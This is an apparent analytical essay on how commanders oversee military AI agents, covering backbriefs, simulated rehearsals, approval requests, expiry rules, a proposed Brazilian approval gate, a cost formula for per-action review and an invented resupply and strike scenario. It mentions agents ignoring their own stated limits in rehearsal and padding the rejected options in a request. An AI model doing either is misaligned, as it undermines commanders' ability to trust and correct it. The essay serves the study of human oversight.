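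An agent's backbrief mostly shows that it received the order, though a commander can easily spot a missing purpose or limit in it. A rehearsal gives stronger evidence of how the agent will act. Staff can connect the agent to a simulation instead of real units and add surprises. Suppose the agent writes that its trucks will stop if civilians block the road. In 20 simulated runs with a crowd on the road, the trucks stop in 17 and drive around the crowd in three. The commander then knows that the agent does not reliably do what it wrote, and can add a firm rule before real trucks move. But the rehearsal tests the agent only against surprises that staff thought to include.

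Armies call this list of facts the commander's critical information requirements. It names what the commander must learn to decide in time, and it has to be short. Cline, Evans and Harrington (2025), in *Priority Intelligence Requirement Management in Divisions and Corps*, write that sensors already produce more data than the intelligence staffs of large formations can handle. A paper from the Joint Chiefs of Staff advises staffs to answer with context instead of isolated data, and to update the list as the mission changes. According to Marine Corps University, commanders also use the list to notice significant deviations from what they expected. With an agent, such a deviation can cancel the approval as well as trigger a report.

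### When nobody on the staff assembled the picture

These routines work partly because somebody on the staff collected the information and remembers where it was sparse. That is no longer true once software assembles the picture and people only interpret it. Pfaff describes this shift in a US Army War College monograph from August 2026. With AI, the fire support staff of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps needed only 20 people for work that had taken significantly more during the Iraq War. But officers who hand over this work may lose track of how the system reaches its conclusions. They are then less likely to notice when a conclusion no longer fits the situation or the commander's intent, yet they may still grow more confident because the system runs smoothly.

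Pfaff's main example is a group of enemy armoured vehicles in a valley. They are too far apart for a defensive position and too irregularly spaced for an attack. The staff suspect that the vehicles are a feint or are protecting something valuable, such as air defences, and search for radio signals and supply traffic that would fit either explanation. If the agent's summary mentioned only a "probable air defence site", an approver could not tell that the staff had observed the vehicles' spacing but only guessed at the air defences.

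Pfaff also uses the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles and mysteries. More data can solve a puzzle, such as what type of vehicle a sensor has found, but may not solve a mystery, such as what the enemy intends. For a puzzle, the agent should attach the image to its approval request so that the approver can look at it. This also guards against answers that are right for bad reasons, like those of a well-known classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. For a mystery, the approver needs the competing explanations. Pfaff would have staff score each one, including the possibility that nothing unusual is happening, on how far it explains, ignores or contradicts the evidence.

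Pfaff proposes about a dozen such measures, to be scored again in every planning cycle so that any decline shows. They are sensible, but the monograph includes no test of them, and some are circular. One is whether the output leads to action that commanders and staff would judge effective, so staff who have stopped noticing errors would give a bad system a high score. People who know the right answers, such as exercise controllers, should therefore do some of the scoring.

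### What an approval request should contain

The table shows how an agent might request approval to move a brigade's only surveillance drone from a river crossing to Pfaff's valley. The details of the request are invented.

| Part of the request | What the agent supplies |
|---|---|
| Action | Move the drone to the valley for 40 minutes |
| Restated intent | Keep the crossing open until 6 p.m. so that the wounded can get out by helicopter |
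| Sources and their dates | Drone video, 2.10 p.m. today; radio intercept, 11 a.m. today; map of tracks, March |
| Observed | 14 armoured vehicles, 150 to 300 metres apart; one short radio transmission |
| Inferred | The vehicles are protecting air defences that could hit the helicopters |
| Rejected options | Send a patrol (two hours); wait for a satellite image (4 p.m.); fly the helicopters further south (nine minutes longer) |
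| Doubts | Nobody has seen any air defences; the vehicles may have spread out only to avoid drones |
| Cancelled if | Enemy troops come within five kilometres of the crossing, the vehicles leave, or the drone has not set off by 2.40 p.m. |

A commander who saw only the first line would probably agree, but one who read the whole request, which takes about a minute, might prefer to send the helicopters further south and keep watching the crossing. The screen could also show the observations before the recommendation, because people resist wrong advice better when they can check the evidence.

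The dates must be those of the original observations, not of the agent's latest summary. Richard and colleagues describe how to ensure this by having the software that connects an agent to its tools and memory, rather than the language model, attach the source and time to each item as it arrives. They also found that systems in use seldom record this information, so a headquarters would probably have to require the supplier to add this feature.

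The list of rejected options is the part of a request that an agent could most easily pad. It might list two absurd alternatives beside the one it recommends, or it might never have considered the best one. A headquarters can require every request to include waiting as an option and, if the agent proposes force, at least one option that doesn't use force. The approver can also ask whether other goals matter and whether success would have unwanted consequences, two of the questions that Pfaff takes from the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton.

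Doubts are more useful as statements, such as "Nobody has seen any air defences", than as a confidence score, such as "78 per cent confident", because a statement shows an officer what to look for. The agent should also mark which numbers it calculated. According to Pfaff, the military planning tool Scale Donovan cannot compute terrain or movement rates, so any travel time it gave would be a guess. An agent connected to a route calculator could calculate the time, but unless marked, both answers would look the same on the screen.

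Pfaff raises a dilemma about blame. Commanders held responsible for what they should have known may avoid systems they cannot fully understand, but if they are responsible only for what they could have known, the machine's opacity can excuse human failure. A stored copy of the request would resolve at least part of this dilemma, because investigators could see what the commander had in front of them. An officer who ignored a stated doubt would have to explain that decision. If the doubt was missing from the request, investigators should turn to whoever built, tested and fielded the agent.

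### Expiry, cancellation and renewal

The facts behind an approval go out of date at different rates. Pfaff separates slow-changing data, such as terrain and policy, from data that sensors supply during the fight. The dangerous facts are those that seem to change slowly but can change quickly. For example, a barracks can become a school while its coordinates stay the same.

Simple arithmetic gives an upper limit on how long a fast-changing fact stays valid. Suppose an image shows nobody within 600 metres of a target, and the weapon is dangerous out to 200 metres. Someone walking at 5 kilometres an hour could cover the 400 metres to the danger area in just under five minutes. A car at 50 kilometres an hour would need 29 seconds. If there is a road nearby, no still image stays valid long enough for a careful approval, and somebody has to watch the site until the weapon is fired.

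An expiry time works without a radio link, whereas an order to cancel has to reach the drone and every agent to which it has delegated part of the task. If the drone's software checks before each action that its approval is still valid, jamming cannot prolong an old approval. Approvals should therefore expire after a short time, or sooner if any of a list of specified events occurs, and no delegated task should continue after the approval it came from has ended.

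The list of events that cancel an approval should also be short, because each can raise a false alarm, and officers who have to renew the same approval all night will soon do it without reading it. Suppose each event has a 2 per cent chance per hour of a false alarm, independent of the others. With 30 events on the list, the software would wrongly cancel the approval in about 45 per cent of hours, compared with about 10 per cent for a list of five.

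Renewal should take some effort for the same reason. The agent could list what has changed since the last approval and which sources it has checked again. After two or three renewals, the officer would have to start from a fresh request. Commanders can avoid some renewals by approving likely changes in advance. For example, an approval for a convoy could name a second route that the trucks may take without a new approval. Richard and colleagues cite a similar arrangement for medical devices, in which a manufacturer can get a limited range of later modifications authorized beforehand.

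### The approval gate proposed for Brazil

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for Brazil's navy, army and air force. A coordinating agent splits a request among specialized agents, each of which can use only certain tools and data. At a fixed step in the software, a human must approve any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems before it takes effect.

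An agent's permissions depend on the kind of work. In administration, it can gather non-sensitive data fairly freely and write reports. For strategic questions, it produces analyses and scenarios. At the operational level, it proposes courses of action that the commander must approve, and at the tactical level it can only raise alerts and make suggestions. Every recommendation comes with a chain of evidence back to its sources. The software accepts orders only from authenticated people in the chain of command, and flags an agent that drifts from its task for human review.

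By the time the gate stops an action, the agent has already chosen its sources. Braga and colleagues would measure the share of recommendations that arrive with a complete chain of evidence. This is worthwhile, but a complete chain shows only what the agent used. It would not show that the agent skipped the aid agencies' reports, so the request also needs to include the options the agent rejected and any doubts about its recommendation.

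They exclude all autonomous kinetic or offensive action. In one example, a joint air defence operation, a human must authorize any effect. That rule would suit a slow, unidentified aircraft, but not a ballistic missile that leaves no time to request authorization.

The proposal is conceptual. Braga and colleagues intend to build a prototype, test it in a simulated exercise, and record how long approval takes and how often humans override the agent. The approval time is easy to interpret, but the override rate is harder, for reasons that become clear once the drawbacks and benefits of approval are written out.

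### When approval per action is worth the delay

Requiring approval for each action helps if the harm it prevents is greater than what it costs:

*p* × *d* × *H* > *f* × (1 − *p*) × *B* + *D*

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the action is wrong | 0.02 |
| *d* | Chance that the reviewer notices a wrong action | 0.5 or 0.1 |
| *H* | Harm that a wrong action does | 1,000 |
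| *f* | Chance that the reviewer blocks a right action | 0.05 |
| *B* | Value of a right action | 20 |
| *D* | Cost of the delay, including the reviewer's time | 3 |

The left side is the average harm that approval prevents, since approval prevents harm only when the action is wrong and the reviewer notices. The first term on the right is the value lost when the reviewer blocks a good action. The delay is added to that because every action has to wait.

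If the reviewer notices half the errors (*d* = 0.5), approval prevents 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10 units of harm. It also causes losses of 0.05 × 0.98 × 20 + 3, or about 4 units, so the net gain is about 6. If the reviewer notices only one error in ten, approval prevents 2 units of harm but still causes losses of about 4, for a net loss of about 2. Approval breaks even when the reviewer notices about one error in five (*d* ≈ 0.2). These values are invented, and only their proportions matter.

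Extra time is worthwhile only if it raises *d*, the chance of noticing an error. Suppose the reviewer who catches one error in ten waits for a new image. The loss from delay rises from 3 to 5, but *d* rises from 0.1 to 0.6, so an overall loss of 2 becomes an overall gain of 6. If the reviewer spends the same extra time on the old image and *d* stays at 0.1, the overall loss grows to 4.

The number of requests also matters. Suppose an officer can either examine 20 requests properly in a shift, with *d* at 0.5, or glance at 100, with *d* at 0.1. Examining 20 gains about 120 units, even if the officer picks them at random, while glancing at 100 loses about 200. A headquarters that requires approval for every action can therefore do worse than one that requires it for a fifth of them.

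The formula also shows why override rates are a poor measure of how well reviewers catch errors. Reviewers override *p* × *d* + *f* × (1 − *p*) of all actions. The reviewer who catches half the errors overrides 5.9 per cent, and the one who catches a tenth overrides 5.1 per cent, a difference too small to detect in a week with 200 requests. Planted errors would provide a measure of *d*, and a second reviewer could estimate *f* from a sample of rejected actions.

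As agents improve, approval becomes less worthwhile for any given level of harm. With *d* at 0.5, the break-even error rate is about 0.8 per cent. By the rule of three, an agent would need about 375 checked actions without an error to show that its error rate is lower than this. If a wrong action does 100 times as much harm, the break-even rate falls to 0.008 per cent and the required record grows to about 37,500 actions. Few agents will build such a record for rare and very harmful actions, so approval should stay for those.

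### Duties that have no price

A military lawyer could object that this is the wrong way to think about killing, because the formula would add an exception to the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. The army could skip checks that do more harm than good on average, which the duty doesn't allow. With an error rate of one in 1,000 and the other values unchanged, approval would prevent 0.5 units of harm and cause about 4, so the army would drop it, even if the harm it would prevent was the bombing of a house.

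The objection is right, and it limits where commanders may use the test. They should first treat the law, the rules of engagement and their own orders as fixed limits, then apply the test only to the actions that remain. Braga and colleagues similarly rule out autonomous offensive action whatever the error rate. Some people also hold, on moral grounds, that a person should make the decision to take a life even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. The formula does not account for that view, and raising *H* would not change this.

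Refusing to weigh the harm of a mistake against the effort of a review would not protect anyone. Reviewers have limited attention, and an officer who spends the night approving fuel deliveries has less of it for a strike. The comparison is legitimate if it is used only to decide where to add a review, but it must never be used to decide how much harm to civilians is acceptable. The allowances for civilian deaths in Gaza that Israeli officers described show how a number set in advance can work as permission.

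Where a duty does require human judgment, *d* is still worth measuring. If reviewers notice only one planted error in ten, their approval verifies little. The commander then has to give them better information or more time, or call off the action.

### Resupply, jamming and a strike

In this invented example, a battalion holds a village across a river and will run out of ammunition and blood for transfusions by 6 a.m. At midnight, the brigade commander tells a planning agent to get supplies there by 5 a.m. using eight uncrewed trucks, to stay off the road to the hospital, and not to draw fire onto the village.

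In its backbrief, the agent restates the deadline and the hospital road but leaves out the village. The commander corrects it, and the agent moves the unloading point to a quarry outside the village. A simulated rehearsal then shows that the brigade's plan to jam enemy drones near the bridge would also cut the radio link to the trucks. The commander therefore has to decide in advance what the trucks may do without contact.

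| Action | Kind of approval | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Checking stocks and road reports | Review afterwards | No approval to expire |
| Driving the trucks | Approval within limits | 4.45 a.m., or if a truck leaves both approved routes |
| First use of the jammer | Approval per action | After six minutes |
| Repeated jamming on the same frequencies | Veto, with 20 seconds to object | 4.30 a.m., or if the supervising officer stops responding |
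| Strike on a rocket launcher | Approval per action, by the commander | After five minutes, or if anyone approaches |

The trucks may use two named routes and choose their own speed and detours along them. If they lose contact, they may continue for 15 minutes and must then stop under cover. Requiring approval for each detour would lose about 3 units each time, assuming an error rate of 5 per cent, a harm of 30 for a late truck, *d* at 0.5 and the other values as before.

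**The jammer.** At 2.20 a.m., an enemy drone heads for the bridge, and the agent asks to jam its control frequencies. Under "doubts", it notes that the village ambulance may use a neighbouring band. The commander has a standing rule against jamming emergency services, so the cost test doesn't apply to that risk. The signals officer narrows the band, which leaves the risk that the jammer will silence the brigade's own radios. Nobody has used the jammer here before, so the officer puts the chance of a mistake at 10 per cent. With *H* at 300, *d* at 0.6, *B* at 40 and *D* at 4, approval gains about 12 units.

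The first burst causes no problems. If that lowers the chance of a mistake to 1 per cent, asking for approval again each time would lose about 4 units, so a veto is enough. But the officer's silence counts as consent only while the officer is paying attention, which the officer confirms by pressing a key every ten minutes. If the key presses stop, the agent must ask for approval again.

At 3.05 a.m., the agent reports a rocket launcher beside a farm, within range of the bridge, and recommends an artillery strike. The commander does not apply the cost test to this request. The request lists a drone video sighting of the launcher at 3.02. It also lists the farm as abandoned, but that entry is from last year, and the agent states that nobody has looked at the farmhouse since. One rejected option is to hold the trucks under trees for 25 minutes.

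The commander asks for a thermal image of the farmhouse before deciding. It arrives at 3.11 and shows nobody apart from the launcher's crew. After consulting the legal adviser, the commander approves the strike until 3.16, provided that the drone keeps watching. At 3.14, before the guns have fired, a van turns into the farmyard. The approval lapses automatically, and the artillery's software will not accept the fire mission without a new approval.

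The commander goes back to the rejected options and holds the trucks. By 3.35 the launcher has driven off, and the trucks reach the quarry at 4.40. The brigade never finds out whether the van belonged to a farmer or to the launcher's crew. If it was the crew's, the commander gave up a lawful strike and left a launcher free to fire on somebody else the next day.
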